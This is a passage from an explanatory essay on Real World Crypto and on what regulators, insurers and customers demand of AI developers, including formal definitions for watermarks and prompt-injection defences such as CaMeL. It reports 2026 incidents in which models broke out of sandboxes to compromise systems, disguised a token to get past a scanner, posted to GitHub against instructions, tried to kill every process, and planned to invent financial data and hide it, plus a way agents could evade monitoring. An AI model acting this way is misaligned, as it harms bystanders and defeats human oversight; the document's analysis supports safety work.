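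This arrangement requires only talks, so researchers can publish a result at CRYPTO and still explain it to engineers. Otherwise they would have to choose between the two audiences, because research conferences normally refuse work that has already appeared. The MPC Alliance told contributors to its *Real World MPC (RWMPC 2026) Workshop*, which ran beside RWC in 2026, that there would be no proceedings and that they could present papers published elsewhere.

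A panel selects the talks, and a steering committee runs the series. Real World Crypto's *The 5th Real-World Cryptography Conference* (2016) lists seven committee members, including both founders and Dan Boneh of Stanford, who was chair by 2025. RWC, like CRYPTO, now belongs to the IACR, and Real World Crypto's *Steering Committee* (2025) lists a member who is the liaison to the IACR's board.

About 500 people attended Real World Crypto in 2016. Walsh put attendance at around 650 in 2020, split evenly between academics and people from industry (*Highlights From Real World Crypto 2020*, 2020). That even split matters more than the size for a meeting meant to bring theorists and engineers together. Nearly 700 people from 47 countries attended in 2025, a record according to the host, INSAIT (*Sofia Hosted a Record-Breaking Real World Crypto Symposium 2025*, 2025). After the 2026 meeting in Taipei,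 CASA gave the usual attendance as more than 600 (*Renowned “Real World Crypto Symposium” Coming to Bochum in 2028*, 2026).

### A prize for being useful

The Levchin Prize is also presented at RWC each year. Max Levchin, a founder of PayPal, donates two awards of $10,000 for practical cryptography. The first awards, in 2016, went to Rogaway and the team behind miTLS, the version of TLS with proofs about its source code. *Max Levchin Prize @ RealWorldCrypto 2016* (2016), by a member of the panel that chose that year's talks, explains that the prize is meant to show a wider public that mathematically opaque work can have a lasting effect on society.

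Later winners include software developers who might not be welcome at every theory conference, as well as researchers who would be. The 2025 awards went to Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and to the developers of CADO-NFS, an open-source program that has factored record-size numbers. Those records help engineers judge how long an RSA key should be, even if the program contains no new mathematics. *Real World Crypto 2026* (2026), a speaker's account, lists the 2026 winners as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, and four researchers who develop Tamarin, the program that found the client-impersonation attack during the design of TLS 1.3.

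Effects on practice take a long time to appear, though. Diffie and Hellman received the prize fifty years after they published their key exchange. A student who needs a job next year can't plan around it, and will still want a paper at CRYPTO.

### "We still have RC4"

Paterson tells the clearest story of an RWC talk that led to a change. By January 2013, he and Nadhem AlFardan had finished the Lucky 13 attack on CBC mode in TLS. The main alternative was RC4, which then protected about half of all TLS traffic. At the Stanford meeting that month, Eric Rescorla, a leading designer of TLS, said something like "we still have RC4 and that's fine". Paterson remembers exchanging looks or emails with a colleague during the talk and quickly calculating how many ciphertexts an attack on RC4 would need.

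RC4 produces a stream of bytes, and the sender XORs each byte of the message with the next byte of the stream. The second byte of the stream should be zero once in 256 times, but it is zero about once in 128. XORing with zero changes nothing, so the second byte of the ciphertext equals the second byte of the message unusually often. If an attacker collects 25,600 encryptions of the same message under different keys, the true value of that byte should appear about 200 times and every other value about 100 times, so she can recover the byte by picking the most common value.

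Most of RC4's biases are much smaller. A bias half as large takes about four times as many ciphertexts to detect, so an attack on a realistic secret can need billions. To get that many, the researchers used a technique from Duong and Rizzo, the hackers behind BEAST, in which JavaScript makes the victim's browser send the same login cookie repeatedly. Paterson says professional cryptanalysts might call the result trivial and would in a sense be right, "but none of them did it".

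AlFardan, Bernstein, Paterson, Poettering and Schuldt announced the attack within months. Böck's slides list three improved attacks, all from 2015, the year the IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS. According to Paterson, the prohibition alone had little effect, and RC4 traffic fell sharply only when the main browser makers switched it off. He also admits that after the improved attacks, researchers had run out of ways to strengthen them. They had created "the illusion of momentum", which encouraged companies to move.

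The meeting's influence on this work is uncertain. The account of what happened in the room comes from Paterson, who helped found the event and was recalling it years later. He also says that Rescorla had asked him "what about RC4?" some months earlier, and that a Japanese team was independently studying the same biases. Someone would probably have published an attack anyway, but Rescorla's remark seems to have made Paterson's group start when it did.

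Paterson had assumed that everyone could just move to TLS 1.2, but through the work he learned why some could not. He learned from Cloudflare's blog posts, among other things, that old phones couldn't run the alternatives efficiently, and from later conversations that hospitals and banks had equipment they could not easily update.

### What engineers asked for

In his 2013 talk, Langley told theorists that their real enemy was him, rather than an adversary with a small advantage: "I am the idiot who will mess up the implementation of your lovely cryptosystem." He asked anyone who proposed a new primitive to supply a fast, careful implementation, good enough that most programmers would use it instead of writing their own.

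He was especially worried about timing, which Lucky 13 had exploited. Engineers knew they should write "constant-time" code, but they couldn't usefully define it as code that always runs for the same length of time, because modern processors switch between programs and change speed as they heat up. Langley offered a better definition: code is constant-time if, when run on a simple abstract machine, it fetches instructions and data from the same sequence of memory addresses for all values of the secrets. A server that hashes an extra block when the padding is wrong fails this test because it fetches more instructions.

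That is close to a security definition, since it specifies what the adversary sees and what must not depend on the secret. It came from an engineer who needed it and knew its weakness, which was the assumption that each instruction always takes the same time. According to Intel's manual, division took longer for some numbers than for others. Langley asked the researchers whether this mattered for cryptography, and said he didn't know.

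Langley and Rescorla disagreed about how to repair systems already in use. Langley wanted workarounds, because the correct fix was often impossible to deploy. Rescorla was less sure, since a workaround relieves the pressure to fix the problem properly, as the patches for the old RSA padding had done. *Study Group* (2013), a series of blog reports from the Bristol cryptography group, also records Rescorla's explanation of why some fixes spread faster than others. A fix spreads quickly if one side of a connection can install it alone, but slowly if one side pays and the other benefits, as when servers had to buy new certificates to protect browsers from forged ones.

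Langley wanted to use one workaround from Marc Stevens at once. Forgers had used two inputs with the same MD5 hash to make a false Microsoft certificate for Flame, malware found in 2012. Stevens showed how to tell from a single certificate whether it was made by this kind of attack. Langley said that browsers could add such a check for SHA-1 to their certificate validation. His notes are evidence that he intended to do this, but not that he or anyone else did.

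At Real World Crypto in 2020, Google described a service that tells people whether their password is on a list of four billion stolen usernames and passwords. The service sorts the hashed entries into buckets and sends back a whole bucket, so Google does not learn exactly which entry the person asked about. The next speaker explained flaws in Google's first version. Some passwords are much more common than others, so the choice of bucket can reveal a surprising amount about the password. The researchers suggested spreading entries over several buckets to even out the frequencies. Google had probably revised the protocol before the talk. If so, the meeting publicised the correction but did not prompt it.

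Mozilla's talk that year was about a simple use of secure multiparty computation, the idea Rogaway had once hoped to take to IBM. Mozilla wanted to know how often Firefox blocked each site on a list, without learning what anyone had visited. For each site, a browser splits its answer, 1 if it blocked the site and 0 if it didn't, into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends them to different servers. Each server adds up what it receives, and the sum of the two totals is the number of browsers that blocked the site. The method is safe only if the servers don't share their data. Theorists can assume that the two parties are independent, but Mozilla had to find a second organisation. It was still looking for one to run the other server, with a different hosting company and in a different country.

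### Did the meeting cause the cooperation?

RWC can't have started the cooperation between theorists and engineers. Bellare and Rogaway had stopped treating theory and practice as separate jobs about twenty years earlier, and OAEP, HMAC and AEAD were all in standards before RWC first met. Rogaway received RWC's first prize for work that had mostly happened without it. The TLS working group also had its own reasons to involve researchers in version 1.3, and held a separate workshop, TRON, to do so.

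RWC probably made contact between theorists and engineers ordinary. In 1995 Rogaway sent the IPsec group a list of errors and got an insult in reply. In 2013 a remark from the stage at RWC helped start a research project the same month. Paterson says that at RWC he sometimes can't tell academic cryptographers from industrial ones, and that large companies now hire many people with doctorates in cryptography. Massimo, for example, went to Amazon's cloud business. But Paterson thinks this hiring grew mainly because companies realised that cryptography is part of their core business, and they might have realised that without a conference.

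The separation also continued after the first meetings. Smart helped organise a seminar in early 2016. The seminar description in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Modern Cryptography and Security* still reported that theorists and systems researchers met in mostly separate places and worked on unrelated problems for years at a time. The organisers concluded that they had found more problems with current research than solutions. One problem was that researchers had little incentive to write explanations for outsiders.

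Contact between researchers and engineers doesn't guarantee that they will listen to each other. The designers of WPA3, a security protocol for Wi-Fi, heard early on that how long it took to run might reveal information about a network's password, and dismissed the attack as impractical. At Real World Crypto 2020, researchers showed how to carry it out.

Real World Crypto hasn't brought together everyone who matters. One talk at the 2026 conference in Taipei was about the technical standards that will accompany the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. In his account of the conference, the speaker complains that people without the right experience often write these standards behind closed doors, and that the public has to pay to read them. He writes that Europe has many of the world's best cryptographers, but they have had to comment from outside.

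## What do regulators, customers and insurers ask AI developers to show?

Outsiders also have trouble reading some of the rules for AI. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government was not publishing its rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The largest developers had met officials at the White House that week to clear up confusion about regulation.

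Most other demands on AI developers are public, so anyone can check what a developer would have to show. A regulator or customer can require a developer to follow a procedure and report on it, reach a certain number on a test, or show that its system has a stated property. The banks relied on procedures and numbers, and no bank standard required anyone to show that an adversary could not forge a payment. Of the three, a demand for a property is the most likely to lead to a definition of alignment, because a developer can't show that a system has a property until somebody defines that property.

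### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intent, but the Act doesn't define alignment. Under a voluntary code of practice, each developer sets its own risk thresholds by sorting risks into measurable tiers and explaining which tiers it considers acceptable.

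OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the EU Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. It describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces the risks that either law covers, and draws on standards such as ISO 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both rely on disclosure. They require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

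The audit rule in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting a process to demonstrating that it works as intended.

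The developer still writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous. A developer could set lax thresholds, follow them and pass the audit. Similarly, the National Bureau of Standards could confirm that a device computed the CBC-MAC correctly without learning whether the CBC-MAC was secure. Publication helps a little, because critics can read the thresholds and object to them.

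Illinois lawmakers defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. They were much less precise about the causes, which include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Act's definitions don't explain when a model has done that. If a user orders a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse, the model evades the user's control by refusing or the developer's by obeying. The lawmakers presumably meant something more dramatic, but an auditor has to rely on the text.

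The states also share exceptions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists one for harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. An auditor would need to work out how much the model contributed, and again the definitions give no method.

Two Californian bills from 2025 concern the people who certify or audit AI. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill defines alignment. SB 813 could still lead someone to try to define it, since certifiers have to write down what they certify and developers would have a financial reason to meet the standard. Developers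 might also look for the certifier with the easiest standard.

### A promise that models behave as intended

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements.

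The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that comes closer to stating a property than anything in the state laws. The companies accept that they need controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", which is nearly what alignment means. They also promise that their models will not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

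The outside auditor, however, assesses whether the *controls* are operating as intended. A company could pass its audit with a model that often does things nobody wanted, as long as its monitoring catches them. Auditing the controls may be sensible, but it doesn't require anyone to define the model's intended behaviour. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, though, so a definition could come later.

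On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. It also calls for a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days. That definition would determine which systems a policy covers, but not how they should behave.

### Insurers and business customers

Insurers have sometimes helped create technical standards. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they wanted to know which electrical products were likely to cause fires. Insurers that cover AI might similarly want to know which systems are likely to lead to claims.

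An insurer can also decline the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI. To exclude a risk, an insurer has to define the technology it won't cover, but it doesn't have to work out what would make it safe.

Some insurers do offer cover. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has sold policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. To set the threshold for "worse than expected", the insurer needs a measurement of how well the tool performed at the start. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with its own standard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. Companies that adopt the standard put safeguards in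 place and have their agents tested.

Business customers mostly bargain over the same terms as in other software contracts: how the supplier may use their data, who pays if the output infringes a copyright, how often the service may fail, and the most the supplier will owe. Suppliers commonly refuse to promise that the output is correct and leave the customer to check it. A customer who worries about what an agent might do can give it fewer passwords, which is quicker than negotiating a clause about its behaviour.

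| Source of the demand | What the developer has to show | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | Process and disclosure, with thresholds the developer sets |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A published approach to risk, and incident reports | Process and disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus an audit of compliance | Process, with thresholds the developer sets |
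| California's SB 813 | That it meets a private certifier's standard | Whatever the certifier chooses |
| California's AB 1405 | Nothing directly, as its rules apply to auditors | Process |
| White House accord | Working controls, and models that behave "as intended" | Process, plus a property without a definition |
| Insurers that offer cover | Safeguards and test results | Process and measured thresholds |
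| Business contracts | Data protection, availability and similar terms | Process and measured thresholds, rarely about alignment |

### Did the incidents of 2026 sharpen these demands?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models got around restrictions on their Internet access. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* recounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

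The most demanding of the state laws was not a response to the break-in, though that failure should be as likely as any to make people ask for more precise guarantees. Illinois had passed the law before the break-in, and Cooley was describing it as recent on 7 July.

That law may not even require a developer to report such a break-in. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, and the Act lists four kinds. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and there are no reports of any here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour. The agents were being tested on hacking, not on deceiving OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exception for tests applies.

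The incident had more effect on what OpenAI required of itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, cites the break-in and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking as reasons for urgently strengthening its safeguards. According to an OpenAI policy statement, Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it. In September the company began to publish reports of unauthorised actions and attempts to evade oversight, including those that had done no harm. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Illinois's definition would cover that only if somebody could connect it to a catastrophe.

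At the end of September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

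The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Under them, developers should stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep records that nobody can alter, and set thresholds for blocking a model that too often recognises it is being tested. Their monitoring of agents should also have "high recall", meaning it catches a large share of misaligned actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

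Nobody can tell whether a monitor has high recall without first deciding which actions were misaligned. If a run contains 200 misaligned actions and the monitor catches 190, its recall is 95%. If reviewers use a stricter standard and count 400, the same monitor may have caught fewer than half of them. A monitor that flags every action has perfect recall, so the figure means little unless the developer also reports false alarms.

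OpenAI responds to such uncertainty partly by putting named people in charge. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. People in that position have a strong reason to want clear criteria, but those with a veto can also act without them, because they can refuse a run that merely worries them.

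OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about its actions. This is good evidence that alignment tests can cost a company money and that it will sometimes accept the loss. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", and said that OpenAI had to find the right line. That sounds more like a judgement than a comparison with a fixed standard.

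By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI did this under public pressure, and the White House was also pressing the industry. But nobody outside the company had specified what a model must do to pass the review.

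### What would "authorised scope" mean?

Judging whether an agent stayed within its authorised scope requires knowing what that scope was. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several cases in which this is difficult. They involve an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods.

OpenAI gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the challenge's instructions tell entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its result on GitHub. A definition of scope that rules this out has to specify whose instructions count and which take precedence when they conflict.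 Most people would automatically put OpenAI's instructions first, but an agent also reads emails, web pages and files, any of which may contain instructions.

In another case, while working on a problem, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

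A company might let an agent read customer files and send email, but forbid it to email a customer's file to a stranger. A list of permitted actions can't enforce that rule, so the definition has to cover the whole history of a task, meaning everything the agent reads and does, in order.

Access rights don't settle the matter either. When many of the model's processes got stuck, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, but it would not have broken any access rule if it had worked. Whoever set up those rights had not imagined that the model would use all of them at once.

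Suppose an operator manages to describe the permitted histories anyway. A definition would then need two numbers:

Pr[the agent's history falls outside the scope] ≤ ε

Pr[the agent completes the task] ≥ δ

The second condition deals with Jain's "laziness". An agent that does nothing never leaves its scope, so it meets the first condition. Cryptographers have the same problem with a scheme that encrypts every message as an empty string, which reveals nothing but is useless. They exclude such a scheme by requiring that the receiver can recover the message.

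If ε is one in a thousand, a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day should expect up to ten violations daily. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks in a row without a violation. The result applies to deployment only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that the match will never be perfect. A cryptographer would also object that the rate is an average over tasks the tester picked, because a security definition also has to cover someone who misuses an agent by picking the tasks on which it fails.

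None of the laws discussed here supplies such a definition. The closest official text is a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents, published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives their definition of a "control incident". One happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures must be meant to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

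This definition improves on "unintended ways" because it identifies the operator as the person whose intentions matter, which would settle the NanoGPT case, and because it doesn't require harm. Under it, the July break-in was almost certainly a control incident. The agencies reasonably leave each operator to define the scope of its own agents. AEAD, the standard definition for encrypting and authenticating data together, also leaves the user to decide which data to encrypt and which only to authenticate.

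But an AEAD user makes that choice by putting data in one place or the other, so it is never in doubt. "Implicit" policies are unwritten, and two careful people may disagree about what they are and about which actions are "significant". Courts settle similar disputes about whether an employee acted within the scope of a job, but they rule afterwards and can take months. A monitor has to decide while the agent is still running.

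The definition also leaves out actions that an adversary directed. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies don't count that as a control incident. This makes sense for investigators, who want to separate a misbehaving agent from an ordinary attack. A customer buying an agent would want protection from both.

OpenAI has made a more exact demand, though it concerns containment rather than alignment. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company's new policy of drawing a strict boundary around "the resources the agent is authorized to use". The boundary has to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts by agents to get through it. This policy has the main parts of a security definition. The adversary is the agent, which can do anything inside the boundary and succeeds if it reaches something outside.

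People can test a claim like that. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and restarted training on 1 October, without access to the live Internet.

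A boundary around resources covers only part of what people mean by alignment. The model that planned to invent financial data could have done so without accessing any forbidden files. Containment also becomes less useful as agents do more work for customers. An agent that books travel needs a payment card and Internet access, so a boundary that lets it do its job also lets it buy the wrong ticket. OpenAI accepts this, and plans to depend more on alignment as models move from training to wider use.

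### Is the pull as strong as it was for cryptography?

Large AI developers have enough money to pay for work on definitions. The Illinois audit rule applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and any of them could afford to hire several theorists. AI failures are also more visible than most of those that prompted changes in cryptography. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. By contrast, Bleichenbacher's attack, which finally moved the PKCS #1 standard to OAEP, was a researcher's demonstration.

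Auditors may turn out to matter most. From 2028, a lead auditor in Illinois will have to sign a report certifying the results, which is a good reason to ask what counts as a pass. The outside evaluators under the White House accord also have good reason to ask. In September, according to PYMNTS, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, called for auditors inside AI companies and for "concrete safety requirements". Cryptographers in the early 1990s had no comparable group that would soon need criteria by a fixed date.

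But these auditors can do their work without a definition of alignment. In Illinois they certify that a company substantially complied with the law and followed its own framework, and accountants have long done that sort of work. Benchmarks may also let customers do without a definition, because a buyer can choose between two agents by comparing their scores, whether or not the scores measure what the buyer cares about.

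Internet commerce also needed public specifications in a way that AI does not. A browser from one company had to compute the same HMAC tag as a server from another, so the designers had to publish exactly how to compute it. Anyone could then analyse the scheme, and researchers did. An AI developer's customers send text and receive text or actions, so the developer can change how it trains the model without coordinating with its rivals. It also has commercial reasons to keep the method secret. This may change a little as agents from different companies start to work in the same systems, since those systems will need a common way to express what each agent may do. Such a specification would cover only permissions, which leave out a lot, as the internal model showed when it tried to kill every process it could.

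The largest difference is that no AI developer can replace its training method with one that provably produces an aligned model. With HMAC and OAEP, theorists had efficient schemes with proofs ready, and the people deploying cryptography only had to choose them. In 2024 Anthropic judged that mathematically guaranteeing the real-world safety of an AI system was probably infeasible. It hoped instead for clear arguments that others could check, ideally with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Stronger demand could fund research on a provably aligned product, but customers have none to switch to now.

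The people harmed by a failure may not be the ones who buy the system. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. Bank customers were in a similar position when they had to bear the losses from a flaw in the PIN system. Laws and lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the harm, but until they do, the developer's customers have less reason to ask for a guarantee.

For these reasons, today's demand looks more like the banks' demand than that of Internet commerce. The banks also had money, audits and detailed procedures, and they went years without definitions. But they could limit their losses more easily, for example by capping withdrawals. Nobody has an equally simple cap for an agent that can write software and use the Internet.

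Precise demands seem more likely to develop first for containment and monitoring, where an outsider can check a claim without having to define alignment. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a way agents at OpenAI could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

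## Has AI deployment produced precise definitions, and could it produce one of alignment?

No law or contract yet specifies exactly what an aligned model must do, but researchers have written precise definitions for several narrower problems since 2023. Three of these problems arose from the use of AI, because people wanted to identify machine-written text, let agents read their email, and let agents spend their money.

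### Watermarks that users can't see

When students began to hand in essays written by chatbots, teachers turned to software meant to recognise machine-written text. It sometimes flagged honest students' work, and it flagged non-native writers of English more often than others. Alternatively, the company that runs the model can watermark its text by adjusting how the model picks words, so that anyone with a secret key can later recognise the text.

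Early watermarks changed the text noticeably. For example, a company could use a hash function to divide the vocabulary in half and make the model favour one half. Someone who knows the division can detect the watermark by counting the words from the favoured half, but favouring those words changes the model's writing and may make it worse. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) argues that a company with a leading model is unlikely to degrade it on purpose, and so defines a watermark that users can't notice.

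Their definition is similar to the closed-box game for DES. The adversary is any efficient program, and it can send any prompts to two boxes. One box always holds the original model. The other holds either the original model or the watermarked version, and the adversary must determine which.

advantage = | Pr[it answers "original" when the second box holds the original] − Pr[it answers "original" when the second box holds the watermarked version] |

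The watermark is undetectable if every such adversary has a negligible advantage. This definition also covers text quality without defining good writing. If the watermark made the text worse in a way an efficient test could detect, that test would be a successful adversary.

Christ and colleagues also require soundness, which means that the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging a text that somebody wrote without the key, such as an honest student's own work. Their remaining requirement is completeness, which means that the detector finds the watermark in any response that involved enough random choice. A model that is asked for the capital of France has only one sensible answer, so its response can't carry a watermark.

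The scheme treats text as a string of bits. Suppose the model gives the next bit a probability *p* of being 1. The software would normally pick a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and output 1 if *u* is at most *p*. The watermarked version does the same, but it computes *u* from the secret key with a pseudorandom function. The detector recomputes each *u* and gives the bit a score:

score = ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0

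In text unrelated to the key, the average score is 1. In watermarked text, 1s tend to occur where *u* is small, which raises the average to about 1.69 for bits where both values were equally likely, but only to about 1.06 where the model gave one value a 99% probability.

If the software used the same values of *u* for two responses, an adversary could notice the repeated choices. Each response therefore begins with truly random choices. After enough of them, the software feeds this opening and the key into the pseudorandom function to generate the remaining values of *u*. Two openings almost never coincide, so these values almost never repeat across responses. Anyone who could detect the watermark without the key could also tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which completes the reduction.

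Companies have promised less than this. According to Christ and colleagues, a project that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in 2022 would guarantee that watermarked text looks like the original only if no two outputs share a long enough passage. Google's SynthID, which watermarks text from its Gemini models, guarantees in its more careful settings only that a single response follows the model's usual probabilities when averaged over all possible keys. Google supported its claim about quality by comparing users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses.

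One reason for the weaker promises may be that full undetectability is hard to achieve in practice. The detector of Christ and colleagues flags a text of *L* bits when its total score exceeds *L* by about λ√*L*, where λ is a security parameter, commonly 128. A response of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), at 17 bits per token, has 17,000 bits, so its score would have to exceed *L* by about 16,700. Even if every bit were a fair coin toss, the expected excess would be only about 11,800, and the detector would miss the watermark. A smaller λ makes detection easier but false accusations more likely. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) still offers two separate schemes, a practical one and a theoretical one with a formal guarantee of undetectability.

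The definition also does little to stop a student who wants to remove the watermark. Christ and colleagues prove that anyone with a fairly strong kind of access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, with a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. Their slides list plagiarism, misinformation and "Pressure from the US government" among the reasons to care about watermarks. But the precise guarantees mainly serve the company, whose model's output keeps its quality, and people who write their own essays. Teachers and governments, who created much of the demand, get a detector that works on people who don't try to evade it.

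### Agents that read other people's text

When a stranger's email contains instructions, an email assistant's model receives them in the same stream of text as its user's request. Simon Willison, the programmer who named this problem prompt injection, wrote in April 2025 that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text while treating another only as material to work on. Developers can train models to resist a stranger's instructions, or use filters to remove them, but neither method is guaranteed to work.

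Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does not depend on the model to tell the difference. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to Bob.

1. A "privileged" model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Bob.
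2. Ordinary software runs the program. For the summary, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the notes but has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The software tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, a policy, which is a function that somebody has written by hand, inspects the tags and allows or refuses the action.

If the notes contain hostile instructions, the quarantined model may return a bad summary. But the program already exists, so nothing in the notes can add a step to it.

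*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states this property formally and calls it "control-flow integrity", a term from systems security. An agent has this property if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't create a new branch.

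Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, go further, with a property called noninterference. Imagine running an agent twice on the same request, with different untrusted data, A and B. For every result that the system labels as trusted, and leaving aside runs that never finish, the definition requires roughly that

Pr[the result is *r*, given A] = Pr[the result is *r*, given B]

This resembles the left-or-right game, with two emails in place of two messages. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data, and they point out that it has no comparable theorem. CaMeL's designers had called formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues proved their theorem in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and it covers the actual program that runs their agent. This is an advance on the 2002 proofs for SSH, which covered a simplified receiver.

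Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. A theorem about data flow doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because a program can explicitly mark some untrusted data as acceptable.

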